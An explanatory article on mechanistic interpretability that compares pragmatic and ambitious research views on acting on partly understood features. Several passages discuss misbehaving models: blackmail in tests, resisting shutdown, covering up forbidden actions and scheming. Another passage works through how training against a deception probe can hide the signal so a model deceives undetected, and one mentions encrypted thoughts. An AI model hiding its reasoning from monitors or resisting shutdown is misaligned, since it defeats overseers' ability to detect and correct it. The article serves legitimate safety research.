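# Whether a partly understood neural feature is useful before its circuit is known

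## What it means to understand a feature partly

A neural network is a large collection of simple arithmetic units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them until the network can perform a task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Developers design the training process but not what the network learns, and they almost never know how it does what it does. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out by studying the numbers inside a network as it runs. Researchers can often find a pattern in those numbers that seems to stand for something, such as French text or a refusal to answer. They can then measure, remove or strengthen the pattern, but they usually do not know how the network computes it or what later parts of the network do with it. Researchers disagree about how useful the pattern is before these things are known.

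*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms for some purpose, such as predicting its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or controlling it more precisely. By this definition, understanding comes in degrees, because someone may be able to predict one thing about a network but not another. Partly understanding a feature means knowing something true about it, such as when it is active or what changing it does, without knowing the full computation that produces and uses it.

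### Activations and directions

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation. In a large model, the list has thousands of entries, one for each unit, or "neuron", in the layer. You can picture the list as a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

Early interpretability researchers hoped to find one concept per neuron, but single neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron is active for several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for concepts in combinations of neurons. A combination in fixed proportions is a direction in activation space. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes a feature as an interpretable property that the network encodes, and formally defines it as a direction in this space. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues,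 2026) does not require a feature to be interpretable. It defines a feature as a subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) and treats whether the subspace means anything as a separate question that needs its own evidence. The usage below falls between these definitions. A feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for some property, though they may be wrong about the property and the network may not use the direction.

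Here is a small example of how people use a feature once they have one. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and a researcher has chosen the direction (0.6, 0.8) to represent some property. The direction has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. On one input, the layer's activation is (2, 1).

- Reading the feature means multiplying matching entries and adding the results: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0.
- Ablating the feature means removing it. The researcher subtracts 2.0 times the direction, which is (1.2, 1.6), and (0.8, −0.6) is left. The feature now reads 0.
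- Steering by +3 means adding three times the direction, which is (1.8, 2.4). The activation becomes (3.8, 3.4), and the feature reads 5.0.

The network then continues from the altered numbers, and the researcher observes the effect on its output. Some researchers ablate a feature by setting it to its average over ordinary text instead of to zero. If that average is 0.5, the result is (1.1, −0.2). This choice can change the result of an experiment, so two ablation scores are comparable only when both use the same convention.

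None of this arithmetic required knowing which earlier parts of the network produced the activation (2, 1), or which later parts depend on it, so researchers can use a feature before they know its circuit. The risk in doing so is that editing one feature can also change another. Suppose a second feature in the same layer lies along (1, 0), giving it a starting value of 2. Because the two features' directions overlap, the second feature's value is 0.8 after the ablation and 3.8 after the steering, even though the researcher meant to change only the first.

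### Why features overlap

Overlap of this sort is probably common. A space of a thousand dimensions has at most a thousand directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly represents far more properties than that. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, this is called superposition. The most thorough account is *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which surveys both the theory and the methods. Its smallest example puts two features into a single number. The number is +1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is. If both are present, they cancel to 0, so the input looks as if it has neither.

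The scheme works as long as the features are rare. If each is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, both occur together on one input in 400. A decoder that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second makes errors only on those inputs, and by the survey's formula it recovers about 95% of the variation in each feature. A linear decoder (a weighted sum plus a constant) recovers half, however rare the features are. The accuracy of a reading therefore depends on the decoder as well as the network.

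Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features do not overlap and no information is lost.

### How researchers find the directions

The oldest tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property chosen in advance. The researcher collects texts, labels each one (French or not French, say), records the activations, and fits a weighted sum of their entries that separates the two groups. The weights define a direction. A probe can miss forms of the property that its examples leave out. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model that may have separate directions for cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as a metaphor. A researcher who trained a cat probe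 only on pet stories would miss the other two.

A method that requires less computation skips the fitting and takes the difference between two averages. Suppose the average activation is (2.5, 2.0) over prompts that a model refuses and (1.3, 0.4) over similar prompts that it answers. The difference is (1.2, 1.6), which scales to (0.6, 0.8) at length 1, the direction in the worked example. The method depends on the two sets of prompts differing in only one respect. If every refused prompt also concerns weapons, the direction mixes refusal with weapons, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. Joshi and colleagues use sentiment and topic to make the general point that an observer who never sees one change without the other cannot tell them apart.

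Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need to be given a property to look for. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, it first turns an activation *h* into a list of coefficients, *z* = σ(*Uh* + *b*), where the function σ sets weak entries to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as *Dz* + *c*. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations while penalising or capping the number of nonzero coefficients. The columns of *D* are the candidate features, and each coefficient in *z* gives the strength of one of them on the current input. Training does not label the columns, so people, or more often other language models, supply their meanings afterwards.

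Researchers choose the length of the list, so it is not a count of the features in the network. Templeton and colleagues (2024) built a list of 34 million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, but Shi and colleagues report that only about 12 million of them were ever active. Shi and colleagues also cite a warning from the makers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, that a list of 30 million entries would not show that 30 million features exist.

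An SAE describes what is present at one point in a network, but not how one layer's features give rise to the next layer's. For that, researchers use a transcoder, which resembles an SAE in form but learns to produce the output of one of the network's processing blocks from that block's input, again using a few active features. This makes links between features easy to compute. Suppose an earlier feature is active at strength 2 and writes along (0.6, 0.8), while a later feature reads along (1, 0). The earlier feature contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the later one's input. The factor 0.6 comes from the transcoder's weights and stays the same on every input, but it describes the real network only as far as the transcoder imitates it accurately. The calculation also takes as given the network's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words.

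### What researchers usually know about a feature

The record of a feature normally contains a handful of facts, starting with its top activating examples, the passages of text on which the feature was strongest. Most written descriptions come from these examples. Researchers can test a description by checking whether it predicts when the feature is active on new text, but Joshi and colleagues note that passing this test shows only which contexts activate the feature and does not confirm its causal role.

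The record also lists the output words that the feature directly promotes. A language model's final step converts the last activation into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Applying that step to the feature's direction shows which words' scores would rise if the layers in between had no effect. The list is quick to compute, but it is of little use for understanding a feature that affects the output through several later layers.

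The researcher may also have results from steering and ablation, usually on a limited set of prompts. Where someone has trained transcoders, the researcher may also see the feature's links to upstream and downstream features. These facts are useful, but features that look alike on the first two kinds of evidence can still behave differently when researchers steer them, as Anthropic's interpretability team showed in May 2026 in its online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

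Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. People skip the checking step most often. Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish between explaining what activates a part and explaining its downstream effects. The standard record covers the causes of activation well but contains much less information about the effects.

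### Circuits

A circuit is the set of components and connections that together produce a given behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the network as a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose edges are weighted connections. They define a circuit as the smallest part of that graph responsible for a task. In their example from image recognition, a feature that detects curves feeds later neurons that represent more complicated shapes.

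Knowing some of the parts falls far short of a full circuit account, which must identify a circuit that is both necessary for the behaviour (remove it and the behaviour fails) and sufficient (remove everything else and the behaviour survives), and explain what each part does. Such an account can surprise the people who produce it. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which express numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

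Even a successful ablation does not meet the full standard. Joshi and colleagues observe that when removing a circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts, the researcher has measured only the effect of that removal. Another set of components might have passed the same test.

The nearest thing to a circuit diagram for a large model is an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others and the output on a single prompt. Researchers build it by replacing parts of the network with transcoders and recording whatever the transcoders fail to capture as separate "error" nodes. Shi and colleagues stress that, with the error nodes included, the replacement matches the original network exactly on that prompt because those nodes account for everything unexplained. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the explained part is complete, and the graphs drawn so far explain only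 a small fraction of what a large model does.

In August 2025, Anthropic's team gave a readable example, also in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They gave a prompt that mentioned a preschool student to a model that can simplify a square root correctly by default. The graph suggested a path from "preschool student" to preschool-age children, although the prompt gave no age and did not contain the word "child". The path continued to features for role-playing as a child, which strengthened a feature for "I don't know". The team was right to call this a proposed subcircuit, because it is a possible route for the behaviour that can be tested by intervening on the features along it.

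### Six levels of claim

"We found the French feature" can mean several things, each requiring different evidence. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels. The table restates their definitions and illustrates each with the same imaginary French-text feature.

| Level | What somebody claims | The French-text feature |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The activations carry some information about the property | A decoder that sees the activations guesses "French or not" better than one that does not |
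| Accessibility | A stated type of decoder recovers the property to a stated accuracy | A linear probe recovers "French or not" with no more than 5% of the variation unexplained |
| Identification | The recovered direction is the network's own, apart from order, sign and scale | The direction is the one in which the network stores French, and not a blend of French with accented letters |
| Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when the recovered features replace the original activation | The layer's activation gives way to a sum of SAE features, and the next-word predictions stay as they were |
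| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Removing the feature makes the model worse at continuing French text, because later layers no longer favour French words |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to | The account says in advance what will happen to an English sentence with a French quotation in it when a researcher disables one of the earlier features |

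The levels run roughly from less to more detailed explanation. Shi and colleagues call them evidential commitments and deny that they form a universal chain of logical implications. Establishing a claim at one level does not establish the claim above it, and a higher claim can hold while a lower one remains unsettled. For example, an edit along a direction that blends two features may have the intended effect, which would establish causal deployment without identification.

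A linear decoder recovers half the variation in each of the two features packed into one number, so the network represents both features even though a linear decoder can't fully recover either. A researcher who required a linear probe to recover 95% of the variation would report a failure, and might wrongly conclude that the network does not represent the feature at all.

A researcher may accurately read a property from a network that does not use it. Hänni and colleagues (2024), whose proof Shi and colleagues summarise, showed that suitable random networks, without any training, let a reader recover whether any two input properties are both present. A successful probe for "A and B" may therefore have found something that is there by accident. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) studied trained models and found single neurons that detect French text in a family of language models called Pythia.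 Ablating one such neuron raised the prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. In the large model, a researcher who can detect French from one neuron therefore learns very little about how much depends on that neuron.

Joshi and colleagues explain the gap in terms of causal inference, which distinguishes observing that two things go together from changing one and watching the other. Suppose the activations at some layer predict refusals accurately. An earlier layer may encode a different concept that influences both those activations and the refusal. The activations would then predict refusals just as well, but changing them might have no effect. More observations of the same kind can't show whether the activations cause the refusal, but an intervention can. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look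 and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

Failures of identification are less obvious, because an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features behind them. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs on them. In one setting, two common designs accounted for about 67% of the variation, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions closely matched any direction the SAE had learned. Another design recovered 99.9% of them in the same setting. The test is artificial, and as Shi and colleagues note, its directions were independent of one another, which one would not expect in a language model. Even so, it shows that fairly good reconstruction is not enough to conclude that an SAE has found a network's features, and in a real model nobody has a list of the true directions to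 check against.

Substitution has a similar weakness. Braun and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve the network's final output instead of the activation. The SAEs did preserve the output, but training runs that differed only in their random starting point produced different features, and after the replacement, the network computed that output differently than before. Shi and colleagues treat this as a reason to check the computation separately from the output.

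Interventions test more directly whether a model uses a feature, but they still don't show the mechanism. In several language models, the representations of the days of the week and of the months each form a circle in a two-dimensional plane. Engels and colleagues (2025) copied the circle from one prompt into another, and in two of the models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this reproduced most of the effect of swapping the whole layer. They concluded that the circle is sufficient to carry the answer when the rest of the layer is ablated, but not that the models calculate with it. GPT-2 small has equally clean circles but got only 8 of 49 questions about days right, so a clean circle can exist in a model that mostly cannot do the task.

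The same limit applies to a refusal feature. According to Joshi and colleagues' analysis, a researcher who changes the feature and sees refusals change can conclude that the intervention works under the tested conditions, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). The researcher can go back to one jailbroken prompt and find a change that would have produced a refusal, but can't extend that result to other prompts without a model of how the parts fit together.

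Evidence for mechanistic faithfulness comes mostly from very small networks. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) studied a network with 50 hidden neurons that had learned to process more features than it had neurons. They proposed that it gives each feature its own code of 5 to 7 neurons, with every neuron shared among 10 to 12 features. If so, moving one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons should make the network output the second feature, and it did in every pair they tried. They also rebuilt the weights from three numbers. The rebuilt network's error was within a factor of 1.13 of the trained network's, while cruder reconstructions were worse by factors of 26 to 56. Shi and colleagues accept the mechanism for the tested model but make no broader claim.

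A feature is partly understood when there is evidence for any combination of the first five levels but not for mechanistic faithfulness, which a full circuit account would have to establish. Most features that people use have evidence of representation or accessibility, and sometimes also evidence from an intervention. Evidence of identification is rarer, and a substitution test usually covers a whole list of features at once, so it provides little evidence about any single one.

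The boundary is least clear at causal deployment. That level requires behaviour to change "through the claimed pathway", but a typical steering experiment checks only that the behaviour changed. Shi and colleagues credit Templeton and colleagues with causal deployment for individual features of Claude 3 Sonnet because the outputs changed in line with the features' descriptions. A stricter reader would first want evidence of the pathway, which is part of the circuit.

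## The view that partial understanding is enough to act on

Some researchers would use a feature as soon as they know what changing it does, and would trace the pathway behind it only if a task required that. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, has made the fullest argument for this approach. The team used to aim to reverse engineer neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues explained why they had given up that aim and urged other researchers to do the same.

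Supporters of this view argue that interpretability researchers have produced useful results while understanding very little of the models involved, and that near-complete understanding still looks far off. They conclude that researchers should judge their work by what it lets them do rather than by how much of a network it explains.

Nanda had been moving towards this position for some time. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summed up his view as being that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Nanda had once thought interpretability had a low chance of being enormously important, but by then he saw a high chance of its being moderately important.

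### Useful results from incomplete understanding

The DeepMind team counts several results as real progress. Researchers have found that models plan ahead before they write, worked out what a model picked up during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), and helped explain why some models deceived or blackmailed people in tests. The team's favourite case is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers steered the model to reduce its awareness of being tested, using a direction computed from a single pair of prompts. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless in that audit.

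In another of the team's examples, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. They came across features that seemed to be active on a name only if the model knew facts about it, and others that seemed to be active only if it didn't. Steering with these features could make a model invent an answer where it would have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to a simple question. Obeso and Ferrando could do this without fully understanding how the model tells familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

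The steering result alone would be weak evidence, because steering along many directions will disrupt a model's habit of saying "I don't know". Nanda and colleagues find this result interesting because the search that found the features was about names and made no reference to declining to answer. The features still turned out to control whether the model declines, which is a plausible role for them.

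The team guesses that a little understanding is so useful because networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors behind their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability research has done well on the legible part and made little progress on the rest. The team is willing to ignore the messy part, or to put limits on how much it could matter, and accepts that its understanding will stay incomplete. It says the decision to change course does not depend on this guess.

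If dangerous behaviour comes from the messy part of a model, a researcher could understand the main factors well and still miss it. Wiblin raised this worry with Nanda, suggesting that someone might understand 90% of a model while the deception sat in the other 10%. Nanda thinks nobody should expect any field of safety research to rule that out with confidence. He says a moderately reliable way of finding deceptive AI would still be very valuable, provided that developers combine it with other safeguards. This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to reduce a risk, but much less useful to someone who has to show that the risk is absent.

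### Why complete understanding looks far off

The first obstacle the team lists is superposition, especially the kind that spreads a feature over several layers. An SAE trained on one layer would find only part of such a feature.

The team also points to approximation error, the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. Larger SAEs still have this error, but they pick up concepts that smaller ones left in it. This suggests that the error includes concepts the model represents but nobody has identified yet, not just interference between overlapping features.

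When a researcher ablates one part of a network, later parts sometimes make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. Suppose a component normally adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and later components add 2 extra points whenever it is missing. The researcher removes it, sees the score fall by only 1, and concludes that the component matters a third as much as it does. Partial understanding also relies on such experiments, so self-repair is an obstacle to it.

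An attribution graph covers one prompt, but people now use models as agents that write thousands of words, choose each word partly at random, feed the words back into themselves, and read the results of the tools they call. The random choices also break the chain of calculation that many interpretability methods follow backwards from an output. Some researchers hope to avoid these problems by building networks that are interpretable from the start, but Nanda and colleagues see no sign that this will become cheap enough for the most capable models.

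These are reasons to expect slow progress, though the team says it cannot rule out that more time and money would overcome them. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, disputed the first reason. He argued that the classic evidence for superposition had been misread and that most neurons in modern language models have one main function. According to the Hindustan Times (2026), in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have a single main meaning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the work is solid but oversold, and warns against comparing the old percentage directly with the new ones.

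Nanda replied that understanding some of what a neuron does is not the same as understanding all of it. He joked that a neuron for pointed objects might, in combination with a neuron for socks, be part of a plan to take over the world, but the point holds. If Cammarata is right, researchers will have a much better vocabulary for describing networks. They will still have to work out how the neurons combine, and self-repair and long agentic runs will be as hard to deal with as before.

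### Proxy tasks

If researchers can't measure progress by how close they are to a full explanation, they need another measure. The team learned this from its work on SAEs, which took up most of 2024. For the first half of that year, it tried to lower the approximation error for a given number of active features, and it succeeded. An SAE with no error would have been wonderful, but that was not going to happen, and nobody could tell what a smaller error meant for an SAE's usefulness. Nanda says he does not think he learned much in those months.

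The team learned more about SAEs once it tried to use them. SAEs were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but they usually did worse than simpler tools when the researcher already knew which concept to look for. The team had also predicted that SAE-based probes would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. As a result, it moved most of its effort elsewhere.

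Its method since then starts from the outcome it wants, the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. The researcher then picks a "North Star", a more limited goal that would bring that outcome closer. The North Star usually concerns future models, so nobody can test it yet. The researcher therefore chooses a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that should track the North Star. They ask whether success on the task would change their mind about how close the North Star is, and if it wouldn't, they choose a different task.

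Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to control what a model learns from training data that contains a misleading cue developers can't realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in a training environment. As a proxy task, they used data in which every example contained the cue and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several ideas failed, they trained the model while ablating the parts of its activations that corresponded to the unwanted concepts. This could, for instance, prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in general. The method required a way to locate and remove the concepts, but not knowledge of their circuits.

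When a project aims to understand something that matters for the North Star, a falsifiable prediction is enough as a proxy task, even if it doesn't look like a safety benchmark. The team insists that the prediction be about behaviour. It regards "this SAE feature has causal effects, and its top examples look like evaluation awareness" as poor evidence, because the claim is stated only in interpretability terms. It prefers a result such as "steering with this vector, which we made from prompts about evaluation, increases blackmail".

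Nanda uses the objective test to catch false insights, since researchers fool themselves very easily, and the North Star to avoid insights that are true but of no use to anyone. A project can meet one standard without meeting the other, and the team thinks interpretability has produced plenty of these useless insights.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A lie detector that recognises only open admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically. Their remedy is to keep looking for flaws in their own tasks, test their methods on different data, and drop any task that no longer tracks the North Star.

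This remedy relies on somebody noticing the problem. The team gives an example from work it admires, in which some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others had to discover it. A small fraction of the training documents given to the investigators were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. The team doubts that this would work on a model with a real hidden goal. It also admits that some important problems have no good proxy yet. For example, future models may reason in lists of numbers instead of words. The team thinks detecting deception in them is extremely important, but it doesn't know what they will look like, so it would rather wait.

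### Starting with the simplest method

Once the task is set, the team tries the simplest methods first: prompting, steering, probing, and reading the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It builds something more complicated only when these fail. The team calls this method minimalism. In the best-known case, it investigated why a Gemini model resisted being shut down, and found the answer by reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt.

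The rule concerns which methods people try first. Nanda and colleagues say they would be delighted if ambitious reverse engineering produced a complex method that verifiably worked on an important task. What counts as simple also depends on the laboratory. For a team that already has trained transcoders and can draw an attribution graph in minutes, the graph is a standard tool. So the pragmatic view is compatible with tracing part of a circuit, provided the results justify the effort.

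### How much to let curiosity lead

Much of the work the DeepMind team admires did not begin with a proxy task. The team allows for this by distinguishing focused projects, which start from a task, from exploratory ones, which start from curiosity and use a task at the end to check the findings.

In an exploratory study of reasoning models, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin took text written by a model trained to reason and measured, word by word, how differently the base model (the same model before that training) would have continued it. The two mostly agreed, but they differed greatly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back on an earlier step. If the base model took over just after "Wait", it backtracked fairly well. This suggested that the base model may already have been able to backtrack but was poor at doing so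 at the right time. To test this, the researchers had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. At those points, they used a steering vector to make the base model backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

The team recommends a time limit for projects like this, normally two weeks. At the end, the researcher looks for a proxy task that could confirm the insight, and moves on if there isn't one. The researcher may extend the limit once. The team also advises against starting with toy models or very small language models, because the quirks of such models may not carry over to the models that matter.

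Jack Lindsey, who leads interpretability researchers at Anthropic, relies more on curiosity. According to Nanda and colleagues, his team takes an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries everything on it, including features, probes and steering, until they understand what is going on. Lindsey finds an objective task useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and he is wary of focusing on one too early.

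One project under Lindsey, led by Christina Lu, began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot presents to its users. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they noticed that the first principal component of their data, the direction along which it varied most, seemed to measure how much the model was acting as the Assistant. They could then test whether keeping the model high on that direction would make it harder to jailbreak and less prone to odd flattery, without making it less capable. If they had insisted on a task at the start, they might never have found the direction.

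Lindsey also argues that researchers should not optimise for some results. If steering a model towards believing that it is in real use makes it misbehave more, that is informative only if nobody chose the steering vector for its ability to cause misbehaviour.

The DeepMind team regards Lindsey's group as unusually successful and attributes this partly to good taste and partly to access. The group is among the first to look inside each new Anthropic model, so it is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks. Most researchers lack this advantage, and the DeepMind team thinks they need the guardrails. Both groups would act on a feature before knowing its circuit, and both want an objective result before they trust their own interpretation. They differ over when researchers should start using that result to guide their work.

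### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. It had spent most of its effort on a long-term programme to reverse engineer neural networks completely. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

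Lindsey stresses that present-day safety work needs interpretability, whereas Nanda's team at DeepMind dwelt on its disappointment with reverse engineering. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Somebody has to find out why and explain it publicly. These investigations often depend on working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which details of its situation drove the decision, and interpretability researchers are used to asking such questions.

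The other reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may no longer catch problems reliably. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore wants to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

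This complicates the case for the simplest method. When the DeepMind team set out its approach, reading the chain of thought was one of its best tools, though Nanda had already told Wiblin that it was fragile. If the chain of thought becomes less informative, researchers who follow method minimalism will turn to the model's internals more often, but they will also lose one of the easiest ways to check what they find there. At present, a researcher who thinks a feature represents deception can compare its activity with what the model writes. If the model writes down little of its thinking, the researcher has less to compare it with.

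Anthropic's team still does basic science. It studies how models think and how they generalise what they learn in training to new situations, and Lindsey wants to be able to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. The team now describes a model's thinking at several levels of abstraction, whereas the older programme tried to build everything up from the smallest components.

### What the argument depends on

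Nanda and colleagues call ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several and say that people can have an impact without it, though they do not say that it is useless or should stop. They think the next researcher deciding what to work on will usually do more good with a proxy task on a modern model. They also argue that ambitious work, like all other work, should have to show results on tasks, a demand they expect to be controversial. They answer "Maybe?" to the charge that they are simply giving up, since they are giving up on complete reverse engineering.

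The case for this approach depends mainly on two premises. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it believes that research progresses faster with regular feedback. It says that either premise alone supports some of the approach. The case depends less on the goal of a safe transition to AGI, because the team would work in roughly the same way towards many other practical goals.

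A reader who expects AGI to be many decades away can drop the first premise. Much of the urgency would then disappear, and the team's preference for problems that might matter in two to five years would look arbitrary. The second premise would still support using proxy tasks, since the team thinks that even long projects generally break down into shorter steps that somebody can check. The team bases this view on its experience across many projects, most clearly the SAE work. That experience is relevant evidence, but it comes from the people who changed their minds, and nobody has run the same research programme both with and without feedback.

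The second premise is also the one that critics dispute. In the comments on the DeepMind post, a reader named Richard argued that it is nearly impossible to predict the benefits of the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world, and then considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected science may produce the biggest discoveries, and wants some of the field to pursue it. But the team thinks that too many researchers already do, because they enjoy it, though it admits that it is hard to tell how crowded ambitious reverse engineering is.

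Richard's objection is strong against the North Star but much weaker against objective tests. Newton could not have named the uses of mechanics, but he could make predictions about a planet's motion that might prove wrong. Someone who accepts the objection can therefore spend years studying a network's mechanism with no application in mind. They don't have to judge the work by how useful a feature is today, but they should still make predictions that might fail.

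## The view that dependable use needs the mechanism

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He published it in the same month that Nanda's team explained its move away from that goal, and he noted in the comments that the opinion was his own and not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team. Gao accepts that less ambitious methods can be more useful in the short term, but he argues that someone who relies on a method without knowing why it works has no idea when it might stop working.

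### What behaviour cannot settle

Gao likens testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by adding lines that print a few values as it runs. This takes many attempts and gives an incomplete, sometimes misleading picture. Programmers who use a debugger, which lets them pause the program and inspect its state, often discover several wrong assumptions at once. Testing from the outside is least informative when two explanations predict the same behaviour. Gao's example is scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. A scheming model and an honest one could give identical answers to most test questions.

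Developers sometimes use unlearning, which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. They then check that the model gets questions on the subject wrong. This check can't show whether the knowledge is gone, because the model will also get the questions wrong if the training has only blocked access to it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to examine models after unlearning and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

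The result supports Gao's claim that looking inside is worthwhile, but it is weaker support for the view that dependable use needs the whole mechanism. Shone and Dunlap chose their neurons using top examples, automated descriptions and readings of what each neuron adds to the output, the same kinds of evidence that pragmatic researchers use.

### Warning before a method fails

Gao also expects AGI to look very different from today's systems, so he wants knowledge that will carry over to it. Researchers who understand why a safety method works can tell which changes to a model might break it. Without that understanding, they are like someone who repairs software by switching settings on and off until it runs.

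Suppose a developer subtracts a "deception" feature and the model stops lying in tests. The feature may carry the model's decision to lie, or subtracting it may just make the model less confident, so that it declines the questions it would have lied about. The test results would look the same either way. But if the second explanation is right, the lies could return as soon as the developer trains the next model to decline fewer questions, a risk that someone who knew the mechanism would foresee.

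*The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay from October 2026, gives the counterexample of steam engines, which people knew worked long before they understood the mechanics. Dependable use can evidently come before theory. This is harder with language models, however, because they change substantially from year to year.

A reader who commented on Gao's essay added that several safety methods work by finding a signal of bad behaviour and optimising against it, which favours models in which the signal is hidden. Suppose that the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier worked example detects deception. On a deceptive answer the activation is (2, 1), so the feature reads 2.0, and the developer penalises high readings during training. Training can lower the reading by making the model more honest, but it can also do so by moving the activation to (1.6, −1.2), where the feature reads 0. Later layers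 can learn to use the information in its new place, so the model continues to deceive people undetected.

The commenter says developers can slow this process by using the signal to guide their choices instead of training against it directly. The commenter expects mechanistic understanding to remain useful for longer, because it lets people correct the cause of a problem and may be more robust to this kind of hiding. That robustness is uncertain, because training that can move a feature can also reroute a circuit, and researchers would have to trace the circuit again to notice. Another commenter raised a worse possibility, that a capable model might in effect encrypt its thoughts and leave nothing for a monitor to read. Even then, some part of the network would have to do the encrypting, and a study of the mechanism might find it.

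### Faithfulness as the standard of success

Nanda's team judges interpretability work mainly by proxy tasks. Gao would judge an explanation by whether it can replace the thing it explains, and he proposes different kinds of tests for features and circuits.

To test a feature's description, a researcher uses it alone to predict the feature's activation on each word of a text, then replaces the real values in the running network with those predictions. If the description captures everything that matters, the network should perform as well as before. Suppose the model's prediction error is 2.00, rises to 2.10 when the researcher ablates the feature, and falls to 2.04 with the predicted values. The description has then recovered 60% of the performance lost to ablation. This test is harder to pass than the usual one, which measures only how well a description predicts when the feature is active.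 A description can do that fairly well and still miss differences in activation strength that later layers depend on.

The usual way to test whether a circuit is sufficient is to remove everything else, but Gao wants to go further, using causal scrubbing. If a researcher claims that a neuron carries only the type of a quotation mark, they should be able to replace its value with its value from any other text with the same type of mark, without hurting performance. If performance drops, the neuron was carrying something the explanation left out. Removing everything outside the circuit can't reveal this mistake, because the neurons inside keep their true values even if the researcher has described them wrongly.

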